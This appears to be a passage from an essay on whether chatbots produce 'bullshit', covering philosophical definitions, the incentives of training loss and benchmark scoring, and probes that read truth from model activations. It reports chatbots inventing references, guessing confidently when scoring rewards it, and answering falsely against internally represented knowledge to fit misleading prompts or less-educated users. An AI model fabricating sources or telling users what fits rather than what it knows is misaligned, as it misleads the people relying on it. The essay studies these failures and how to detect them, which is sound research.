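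Stokke and Fallis (2025) explore a different idea, that a bullshitter is not "guided by the truth". A speaker is not guided by the truth if she would make the same statement for the same reasons whether or not she believed it. They illustrate this with two liars. Louise wants to sell an umbrella to a man going to Chicago, so she tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, which she believes is false. She would still have said it to sell the umbrella if she had believed it. Jerry wants to stay at home and watch television, so he turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he is eating with his mother. If he had been eating with her, he would have said so because it was true. Louise is therefore both lying and bullshitting, while Jerry is only lying. Stokke and Fallis propose this tentatively, and admit that explaining why Louise really differs from Jerry is a challenge.

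They wrote the test for people, but one can adapt it by asking whether a program's answer would change if its information changed. If the training texts had consistently named another journal, the chatbot would most likely have named that journal instead of *Raritan*, so on this test the *Raritan* answer is not bullshit. The invented reference is harder to judge, because the training texts contain nothing either way about an article that does not exist. If the chatbot would supply the same title even with information that the article was fictitious, the answer is bullshit; otherwise it is more like a bad guess. Only experiments on the model could show which it is.

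The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use much of language for goals other than stating truths, such as making a promise or naming a ship. Easwaran (2023) modifies Frankfurt's account because a definition that counted all speech without regard to truth as bullshit would include these uses. In a passage that Stokke and Fallis quote, Easwaran gives two ways to bullshit. In one, the speaker's main goal does not involve getting hearers to believe what she says by trusting her honesty. In the other, that is her goal, but she has no belief about whether what she says is true.

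If a chatbot has no such goal, both of its answers are bullshit in the first way. If training has given it something like the goal of being believed, how the answers are classified depends on whether it also has something like a belief. It is easier to attribute to it a belief about where Frankfurt's essay appeared than a belief about an article it made up.

Easwaran also applies his account to other speech acts and to activities in general, and some philosophers have extended the concept of bullshit to questions. On one view, a question is bullshit if the person asking does not care whether the answer is true. This does not affect the two references, but it matters for other things that chatbots write. Suppose the chatbot asks what the student's essay is about before it recommends an article. If it would have recommended the same article whatever the student replied, a critic might reasonably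 call the question bullshit.

### Carelessness

Some people care a great deal about truth and still talk bullshit. Victor Moberger's example is the sincere believer in astrology. According to Cova, Moberger (2020) defines bullshit by a lack of epistemic conscientiousness, meaning the speaker does not take the steps needed to make sure her statements are true. Of the four hotel clerks, the negligent one is a bullshitter on Moberger's definition but not on Frankfurt's.

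The chatbot checked neither of its references. If a program can lack conscientiousness simply by not checking, both answers are bullshit on Moberger's definition. If it had copied each reference from a library catalogue, neither answer would have been bullshit in this sense.

Quassim Cassam's "epistemic insouciance" is a similar disregard for truth or inquiry, but he regards it as a vice in a person's character. A chatbot without attitudes cannot have this vice, so neither answer displays it. A company that released a chatbot without caring how often it invented sources might well have it.

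Cova's main objection to definitions based on carelessness uses a case with the same structure as the two chatbot answers. John generally trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. One documentary claims that homeopathy can cure cancer, and another that homeopathy does not work. John is equally careless in both cases, so a definition based on carelessness must treat both of his statements alike. Cova thinks it is right to say that John spouts bullshit when he repeats the false claim, but odd to say so when he repeats the true one. Cova also fears that such definitions would count most of what anyone says as bullshit, because most people check claims about as much as John does before passing them on.

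Moberger could reply that trusting a documentary is often reasonable, while trusting next-token prediction to produce references is not. That is a good reply about John, but it means that the reliability of a source matters as well as how much checking somebody did. Some rival definitions come closer to this by treating speech without adequate evidence as bullshit. Under those definitions, only one of the two chatbot answers may be bullshit, because many texts place Frankfurt's essay in *Raritan* and none supports the invented article. This leaves open whether text that shaped a program during training counts as evidence that the program has.

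### Fisher's account of mindless bullshitting

Fisher (2024) avoids several of these difficulties with a definition designed for machines. She starts from Stokke's summary of Frankfurt, in which a bullshitter is indifferent to truth, tries to hide this indifference, does not care what the audience believes, and cannot be lying at the same time. Fisher reworks only the condition about truth and does not use the account based on questions under discussion. Like Hicks and his colleagues, she assumes that some bullshitting involves no intention to deceive.

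Fisher does not think the condition about truth applies to a chatbot as it stands, because a program without intentions may not be saying anything, just as wind in the trees isn't when it makes a noise like "shhh". She answers this objection by arguing that a chatbot's output plays the same part in a conversation as a person's answer would, and that its designers built it to do so.

She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" as answering a request for facts with a factual claim without first assessing whether the claim is true. A program without attitudes can do this if it has no procedure for checking. Both of the chatbot's references are mindless bullshit, because the program checked neither.

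Fisher concludes that language models can bullshit but need not. They do it whenever they generate text by next-word prediction without further constraint, which she calls their default way of working. Developers could prevent it by having a program check a draft against other sources and remove or flag doubtful claims before the user sees them. A program could also recognise a request for facts and pass it to a search engine or a calculating system, or retrieve a statement from an external source. How prone a model is to bullshit therefore depends on how its makers built it.

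In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it answered the same request by saying that no such incident was documented. Fisher first thought ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she adds in a note that it apparently had not, because other users had still obtained false accounts with the same or similar requests. The example therefore illustrates what a check would achieve, but it is not evidence that OpenAI had added one.

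Fisher sets a low bar for avoiding bullshit. A program that checks its claims against poor sources is not bullshitting, just as a person who sincerely believes a bad newspaper is not. Even a program that checked its claims and released only the false ones would not be bullshitting, though she says it might be doing something like lying. This is faithful to Frankfurt, but a chatbot that avoids bullshit in her sense may still not deserve people's trust.

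A harder case is a chatbot that was rewarded for correct answers in training but checks nothing when it replies. Fisher says that "available information" must constrain the output, but also that the crucial issue is whether the program has a built-in verification procedure. Training for accuracy could meet the first criterion without the second. A thermometer also meets only the first, and its readings are not bullshit, which suggests that constraint is the better criterion. By that criterion, the *Raritan* answer is less clearly bullshit, even without a check, because the training texts constrained it.

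### Judging the text alone

Frankfurt, Moberger and Fisher give process-based definitions, in which something is bullshit because of how a speaker or program produced it. In output-based definitions, like Cohen's, it is bullshit because of a fault in the product itself. Cohen defended this approach by pointing to how people argue about difficult authors. Someone defending Hegel against the charge of bullshit tries to show that his sentences make sense, not that he cared about truth.

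Cova develops an output-based account from cases in which the writer was careful about truth. An American comedian who had worked as a waiter in France joked about a dish of fish and potatoes called "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". The menu's writer made sure that the name matched the food. Similarly, a student who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet can truthfully claim on a CV to have been responsible for data management and integrity. Cova thinks both are obvious bullshit and that no process-based account explains why.

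On his definition, a claim is bullshit if it meets two conditions:

1. Somebody presents it as an interesting contribution to an inquiry, or it appears to be one at first sight.
2. A minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find it much less interesting.

Such an inquirer understands the terms involved, can spot obviously bad reasoning and knows what most people in the community know. Looking closely means working out what the claim means and checking it against information that is easy to find. Cova includes these limits so that a bold scientific hypothesis does not count as bullshit merely because a colleague refutes it after years of work.

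The invented reference is bullshit on this definition, because it seems to be just what the student needs and a quick search turns up nothing. The *Raritan* answer is not, though it would be if the chatbot had added enough praise for a landmark publication to make a date and a journal title sound like a discovery. But the verdict on an invented reference depends on how easy it is to check. If the chatbot had attributed the article to an obscure journal with no online index, an ordinary inquirer might never discover that the article did not exist. The reference would then not count as bullshit, although the chatbot invented it in the same way and the student would be worse off.

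Wyatt (2026), a philosopher at the University of Waikato, presented a simpler output-based account of machine bullshit at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference in July 2026, following up a suggestion by Gunkel and Coghlan. In his slides, *Output first*, he calls an assertion bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but furthers none of the inquiry's aims. His example is a ChatGPT list of five nonexistent articles. He contrasts this with a useful report by Anthropic's Claude, which identified real flaws in the arguments in one of his drafts. By the same reasoning, the student received one piece of bullshit and one useful answer.

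Wyatt also has a definition of bullshitting that does not require a mind. Something is bullshitting if it is carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. He imagines a model trained only on medical articles and trained to answer every question. It is disposed to produce bullshit when a user asks when Sally Hemings was born. Another model, trained on many texts about early American history and trained to answer only when it has the information, is not disposed to do so. Wyatt concludes that language models bullshit some of the time, and that they are bullshitters in "only a rather weak sense".

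Both accounts let people call a chatbot's answer bullshit without first deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs or intentions. Wyatt sees this as a large part of the appeal, but his definition applies only to assertions, and some philosophers deny that chatbots make any. Cova's wording avoids this problem because it only requires a claim to appear to contribute something.

The four hotel clerks, who all gave the guest the same false answer, show the drawback of output-based definitions. Such a definition must classify all four answers alike, because the sentence and the situation are the same. On Wyatt's definition, even the sincere clerk who had just checked the museum's website produced bullshit, since his answer did not further the guest's inquiry. Cova's definition at least excludes honest mistakes that are hard to expose. Wyatt's simpler version leaves out the condition about an ordinary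 inquirer, so it counts a failed contribution as bullshit however carefully somebody made it.

The reverse problem is true text produced carelessly. Suppose a chatbot guesses the year of an obscure essay and happens to be right. On Wyatt's definition this isn't bullshit, because the answer helped. In Frankfurt's terms the answer is a perfect counterfeit, and a definition based only on output can't explain what is wrong with it. This matters to a user deciding whether to rely on the chatbot's next answer, because a lucky guess is a poor reason to trust it.

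Wyatt can reply that his account of bullshitting covers the guess, since guesses at obscure dates are usually wrong. But the threshold of "more often than not" is high. A chatbot that invented one in five of its references would not be bullshitting by this standard, though few researchers would tolerate that many fabrications.

### A detector that sees only text

An output-based account suggests that bullshit can be detected by examining the text. Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2025) tried to do this at the University of Cambridge in *The BS-Meter*, although they used Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. They collected 1,000 *Nature* articles and asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to write a *Nature* article for each title. ChatGPT's versions contained invented data, unconnected arguments and long, vague passages in a scientific style.

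The team then trained two programs, called classifiers, to tell the two collections apart. One used the words that were distinctive of each document. At first it recognised real articles by the word "figure", which ChatGPT's plain text did not use, so the team removed that word and a few like it. The other, built on an older language model called RoBERTa, used the contexts in which words appeared. Both were 100 per cent accurate. The team combined the two classifiers' confidence into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means that a text resembles both collections equally, and higher scores mean that it is more like ChatGPT's papers.

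They applied this "BS-meter" to writing by people. Forty-five manifestos from British general elections between 1945 and 2005 scored 49.36 on average, while 45 transcripts of everyday speech, from lessons to casual conversations, scored 9.40. They also tested texts associated with what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which even the people who hold them cannot justify. Fifty such texts, including corporate mission statements, averaged 52.47, while 50 texts associated with more plainly useful work, including repair instructions and biographies of engineers, averaged 28.87. The difference was not statistically significant for one of Graeber's five types of bullshit job, held by people who patch up problems that somebody could fix for good.

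These differences are large, but it is unclear what the scores measure. The two training collections differ in author as well as in truth, since people wrote one and a program wrote the other. Neither contains accurate text by ChatGPT or fabricated science by a person. A classifier could therefore separate them perfectly by recognising ChatGPT's style, without detecting anything connected with truth or concern for it. A separate AI detector rated one of the high-scoring useful-work texts, some advice on building a wall, 84 per cent likely to be machine-written, which suggests that the classifier may be responding to style.

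The manifestos' average is also almost exactly at the midpoint, so they resemble ChatGPT's papers about as much as they resemble *Nature*. That hardly supports the team's remark that "politicians talk like ChatGPT". The researchers acknowledge that "we can only say that the detector reliably detects some patterns of language use", yet they make the much stronger claim that the results are compelling evidence that they are measuring bullshit. A better test would compare ChatGPT's fabricated papers with accurate summaries it wrote of the same research. If the scores differed, the meter would be responding to something besides authorship.

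Even an improved meter would do little to help the student, because the invented reference and the *Raritan* reference have the same form, and nothing in their wording shows that only one of the publications exists.

### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that the chatbot looked nothing up, and it treats the absence of any concern for truth as indifference.

| Definition | What makes something bullshit | The invented reference | The correct reference |
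|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks and colleagues (soft bullshit) | Indifference to the truth of the utterance | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Cohen | Obscurity that nobody can clear up | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Stokke and Fallis, 2017 account | No concern for whether the evidence supports the answer | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Stokke and Fallis, 2025 test | The speaker would say the same for the same reasons, believing it or not | Bullshit if contrary information would not have stopped it | Probably not bullshit |
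| Easwaran | No goal of being believed through trust, or no belief either way | Bullshit | Bullshit, unless the chatbot has something like that goal and a belief |
| Cassam (the attitude behind bullshit) | A person's disregard for truth or inquiry | Does not apply without attitudes | Does not apply without attitudes |
| Moberger | Failure to take care over truth | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Speech without adequate evidence | Nothing sufficient to support the claim | Bullshit | Not bullshit, if training text counts as evidence |
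| Fisher | A factual claim that the program has not assessed for truth | Bullshit | Bullshit, unless constraint by training text is enough |
| Cova | Seems interesting, but a basic check deflates it | Bullshit, if it is easy to check | Not bullshit, unless inflated |
| Wyatt | Furthers none of the inquiry's aims | Bullshit | Not bullshit |

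## What next-token prediction and test scores reward

By several of the definitions, the chatbot's correct answer about *Raritan* is not bullshit if the training text constrained it. How closely training ties answers to the facts depends on what developers reward. In next-token prediction, they score the model with a formula called the cross-entropy loss. They compare models mostly by test scores, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

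### The loss function

For each token of the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01. Developers adjust the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over the text.

Suppose the training text completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 80 per cent of the time and with "Sydney" 20 per cent of the time. If a model gives "Canberra" the probability q and "Sydney" the remainder, its average loss on that word is

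L(q) = −0.8 × ln(q) − 0.2 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.50 at q = 0.8, and 0.93 at q = 0.99. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.8, where the slope of the curve, −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), is zero. A model that was certain of Canberra would have an infinite loss on the first page that named Sydney. For any number of possible continuations, the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

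The best predictor therefore gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.2, and a program that draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities will name the wrong capital one time in five. A program that always takes the most probable token would instead answer "Canberra" every time, but it would always be wrong on a question that most writers get wrong.

The probabilities depend on context. Suppose half of these sentences come from encyclopedias, which name Canberra 99 per cent of the time, and half from casual posts, which name it 61 per cent of the time. The overall figure is still 80 per cent, but a model that can tell the two kinds of page apart can reduce its average loss from 0.50 to 0.36 by using a different probability for each. Training thus rewards a model for recognising encyclopedia text. The model will then say "Sydney" 1 per cent of the time when a user's question reads like the start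 of an encyclopedia entry, and 39 per cent of the time when it reads like a casual post.

### Whether prediction tracks truth

The main reason for calling next-token prediction indifferent to truth is that the loss measures only how well a model matches the text. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, whom Hicks and his colleagues quote, wrote in 2022 that nothing in the design of language models equips them for arithmetic or reasoning about time, and that models get such questions right because they happened to put together relevant strings from their training data. On this reading, a chatbot that does better than guessing may still be bullshitting, as Hicks and his colleagues argued.

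The opposing reading starts from the fact that most text is about something. A model that had only stored strings would incur a heavy loss on any sum it had not met before, such as 347 + 586, while a model that could add would give 933 a probability close to 1. Training therefore favours addition over storage if the model has the capacity for it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes a related point about statements such as 572 < 120523. A model can learn the rule behind them from examples, so it has no statistical reason to get them wrong. This argument concerns what the loss encourages, and a particular model may still fail to learn the rule.

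These readings conflict less than they seem to. A model predicts the casual posts best if it represents both the capital and the common mistake about it, and in that setting it will still produce "Sydney" 39 per cent of the time. Kalai and Vempala conclude more generally that we should expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to produce falsehoods if its goal is predictive accuracy. The loss can reward a model for acquiring information about the world without rewarding true answers. Determining whether a given model has acquired that information requires measurements inside it.

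The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. As Kalai and Vempala point out, a model trained on whole documents at once would therefore have the same statistical objective as one trained to predict the next token. Some explanations of chatbot errors blame generating text one token at a time, since a program may begin a sentence that has no true ending. That can happen in practice, because a model has limited computing power. But because the objective is the same, "it only predicts the next word" is a weaker criticism than "it only matches the text".

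### Where the truth and common text diverge

Researchers can tell the readings apart by testing models on questions that people often answer wrongly in writing and on questions that hardly anybody has written an answer to. A model that merely matches text should repeat the common mistake on the first kind and do poorly on the second, while a model whose answers follow a representation of the world should do better on both.

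Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2022. According to *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), they designed the test to find out whether models repeat common misconceptions instead of answering truthfully. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites their paper as evidence that language models replicate errors in their training data, and adds that post-training has since reduced such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

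TruthfulQA is therefore better evidence about next-token prediction than about a present-day chatbot. Researchers still use it, partly for convenience. The 2026 study chose the multiple-choice version because a program can mark the answers without interpreting free text. But a good score now may result from post-training. A bad score is also ambiguous, because even the best possible predictor would repeat a misconception in a setting where most writers do. Such a score would show that the model's output follows common text, but not that the model lacks the correct information.

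Few people have written about how many times a letter appears in a particular word. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta's chatbot and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The researchers attribute the errors to the way models receive text, in this case as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. Its answer depended on the word's spelling, as a truth-sensitive speaker's would. But DeepSeek had trained R1 further with reinforcement learning, so its success does not show what next-token prediction does alone.

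### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, and training text may mention them only once or never. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts text well must produce falsehoods about such facts at a certain rate, even if everything in its training text is true.

Kalai and Vempala's proof relies on a form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, if a calibrated language model generates each statement in a group with the same probability, those statements must on average appear in real text with that probability.

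Suppose a model's training text consists of 1,000 notices, each giving one person's birthday, and 200 of them are about people mentioned nowhere else. The share of observations that occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next one will be new, according to a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. So about 20 per cent of further notices from the same source would give the birthday of someone who is not in the training text. A calibrated model must also give unfamiliar birthdays about 20 per cent of the time. But nothing in its training shows which unfamiliar birthdays are real, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20 per cent will be false.

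In general form, with a probability of at least 99 per cent over possible training sets,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two small terms

The small terms shrink as false possibilities increasingly outnumber true ones and as the training text grows. The result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the facts are arbitrary, so no unseen statement looks more likely to be true than another. The result would not apply to the lunches of someone who eats the same thing every day, because a model could learn the pattern.

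The theorem does not explain invented references well. Authors, libraries and publishers advertise published work, so most titles should appear many times in the training text, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent them. Chatbots have nevertheless been notorious for doing so. Limited capacity is a likely cause, since a network that must store everything in its parameters records titles less reliably than a database does. The nonexistent article on tourists and museums was therefore probably avoidable, unlike a wrong guess at an obscure person's birthday, at least for a model trained only on next-token prediction.

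*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns, tested the relationship empirically. They found that the weights on the two main terms varied considerably with the model's type and size and with the data. They also point out that the miscalibration term requires the true distribution of facts, which nobody can observe outside artificial settings. Kalai and his co-authors read this work as largely supporting the link. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes err from the stronger conclusion that its error rate is close to the share of unseen facts. The weaker conclusion would hold even if the model produced only one falsehood in a million, so the rate matters more in practice.

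Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions, and to training text that contains admissions of ignorance. They compare generating text with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Their test set is half genuine statements and half random errors, and the model sorts them by whether it gives a statement more than a set probability. They prove that

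rate of generated errors ≥ about 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

again apart from terms that are usually small. If the statements concern birthdays that the model never met, it can only guess, so it sorts half of them wrongly and nearly all the birthdays it generates will be false. If they concern spelling, it sorts almost all of them correctly and the bound is close to zero. Country capitals, which recur constantly in the training text, seldom cause trouble either. How far the output of next-token prediction varies with the truth therefore depends on the subject, which counts against calling all of it truth-indifferent in the sense of not varying with the facts.

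A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability has represented its ignorance correctly, but the program then draws one date and prints it as a plain statement, so the uncertainty is lost. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A person who didn't know would normally say so. Training on text does little to encourage a model to do the same, because writers who don't know a birthday rarely mention it.

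None of this makes falsehoods inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never invents anything because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system would predict text very poorly. Developers have to give up some calibration to make a model more reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

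### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, yet confident falsehoods persist. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers and the public use to rank models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. This scoring rewards guessing, as it does when students bluff in an exam. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0, so a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

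The researchers found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale, but a reply that admits ignorance may still score lower than a passable one containing made-up claims. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same flaw in four other well-known tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

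*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) revises the argument and gives an example from two of OpenAI's models. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scores slightly higher on accuracy.

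Right-or-wrong marking is sensitive to truth, since only a true answer earns the point. It rewards a model for choosing the most likely answer, and so pushes output towards the facts more directly than next-token prediction does. But the mark doesn't depend on whether the model had good enough grounds to answer. A hotel clerk trained on such tests would give the most likely opening hours he could think of and sound equally sure every time. His answers would be sensitive to truth, but he would misrepresent how much he knew, which is close to what Frankfurt disliked in the bullshitter.

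The explanation also comes mostly from OpenAI's staff, who put much of the blame on tests that the whole field shares. But developers decide which scores to pursue. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already rank no answer above a wrong answer. Accuracy scores don't. If a company knows this and still selects its models by accuracy, Bergstrom and Ogbunu's charge against the designers has some merit.

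*The Missing "I Don't Know"* observes that changing how a benchmark is scored changes training directly only when the benchmark is also used as training data. GSM8K is used this way. In one common reinforcement learning method, any response without a number that matches the correct answer gets zero reward, which discourages the model from declining to answer.

### Charging for wrong answers

Some exams, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the SAT, have already used the proposed remedy of deducting marks for wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" scores 0, then a model with a probability c of being right can expect to score c − (1 − c) × L by answering. This is positive only if c exceeds L/(1 + L). With L = 3 and c = 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain.

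| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 60 per cent confidence | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 per cent |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50 per cent |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75 per cent |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90 per cent |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold as 2, but its own formula yields 3, the figure in the *Nature* article.)

Kalai and colleagues also propose that testers state the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric", and do so in the established benchmarks that developers already compete on, since separate tests for hallucination rarely reach the leaderboards. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed.

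| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with safeguard | Stated penalty of 1, ordinary | Stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would drop it. When the question stated a penalty, the safeguard raised every score.

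The ordinary answers are just as relevant to the dispute about bullshit. When the researchers deducted a point for each error without telling the models, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. When the question mentioned the penalty, the two models scored 0.18 and 0.22. All the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. A program whose abstentions had no connection with its chance of being right could not improve its score this way, because it would drop right answers at the same rate as wrong ones. But the connection was weak. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models' ordinary scores were negative, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them.

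### Objections and adoption

A penalty for wrong answers makes it worthwhile for a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but the model may misjudge how likely that is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a similar marking rule. The overconfidence in the SimpleQA experiment is an example of such misjudgment.

Researchers also disagree about whether one model can follow every threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it can, if the question states the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues to train a model on randomly chosen thresholds failed, which they attributed to a noisy training process. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a model's limited capacity prevents it from performing as well as possible under every penalty at once. If they are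 right, developers will have to choose how cautious a chatbot should be, which will favour some users over others.

Test marking is also only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes it as amplifying errors that have other sources, such as flawed data. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites it alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The proof and OpenAI's claim need not contradict each other, since a model that answers "I don't know" avoids stating a falsehood but presumably still fails to match the correct answer.

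The paper that proposes the remedy concedes that ordinary users seldom state how confident they want an answer to be, so a model may behave well under a stated penalty and still guess in conversation. A test that conceals its penalty is closer to everyday use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) runs such a test on commercial systems that look up documents before they answer. It deducts 4 points for each error without telling the systems, to measure how readily they abstain as sold.

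Other tests use milder penalties for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which cites Kalai and his colleagues as a reason for the change, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100, so a model that is right and wrong equally often scores 0. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that works the same way. On average, a guess made with 60 per cent confidence gains 0.2 of a point under these rules but loses a whole point under the rule in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*.

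## Evidence from inside language models

A model can acquire correct information by learning to predict the next token, yet not state that information. Researchers look for it in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token at each layer as it makes a prediction. If these numbers differ systematically between true and false statements, the model carries information about truth, regardless of what it writes.

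### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build one for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", on six topics. They fed each statement to a language model and recorded the activations of one layer at the final word, a list of 4,096 numbers that can also reflect the earlier words. The probe received only these numbers, not the text, and returned a figure between 0 and 1. Training left the language model unchanged and adjusted the probe until the probe's figures came closer to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.

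The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers who use linear probes speak of a "truth direction". Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network instead of a linear probe.

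A probe could score well by learning what true sentences about one topic, such as cities, have in common, so the researchers trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71 per cent for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent for LLaMA-2-7b, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. OPT scored only about 54 per cent when the researchers gave it a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether statements were true. Its activations therefore carried information about truth that its answers mostly did not reflect.

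The probe's ratings did not simply track how probable the text was. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but the probe rated the first statement 0.03 and the second 0.62. The probe did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had written. It classified about 70 per cent of them as true, when fewer than half were, and using the best layer it was right 64 per cent of the time. A stricter cut-off raised that to 71 per cent. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the probe might accept any sentence that seemed plausible, which would be a serious weakness in a test for bullshit, because bullshit is usually plausible.

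### A probe without labels

People supply the labels for such a probe, so it can learn their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels by using a rule of logic: a clear yes-no question cannot have both answers. They turned each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". They then trained a probe to give these statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimize

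(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes uncertain outputs. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Nothing in the formula refers to the correct answer. The team also adjusted the activations to remove the difference between sentences ending in "Yes" and in "No", since a probe could otherwise satisfy the formula by telling those two words apart.

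Over ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent.

Burns and his colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. Most models coped, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe on UnifiedQA's activations scored 82.1 per cent before the change and 83.8 per cent after. The correct information was still there, but the answers followed the wrong examples, much as a person might know the answer but say whatever fits the conversation. Training a model to predict text could produce this behaviour, because false text is often followed by more false text.

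*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) mentions another case, from work by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Chatbot-style models gave more false answers when the prompt included the biography of a less educated user. The models' lack of knowledge cannot explain the extra errors, because the same models did better when the biography described a more educated user.

### Probes and the word "not"

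The main objection to these results is that the probes may have detected something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30b, a larger model. Its accuracy on scientific facts was 81 to 83 per cent, depending on the layer. They then tested probes on negated versions of the facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

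The unsupervised method did no better. On pairs of a simple sentence and its negation, it scored between 50 and 57 per cent. The lowest possible score is 50, because the scoring allows a probe to swap "true" and "false". The method satisfied the formula mostly by detecting which sentences contained a negation. The team's adjustment was supposed to prevent this, but it did not work on these sentences.

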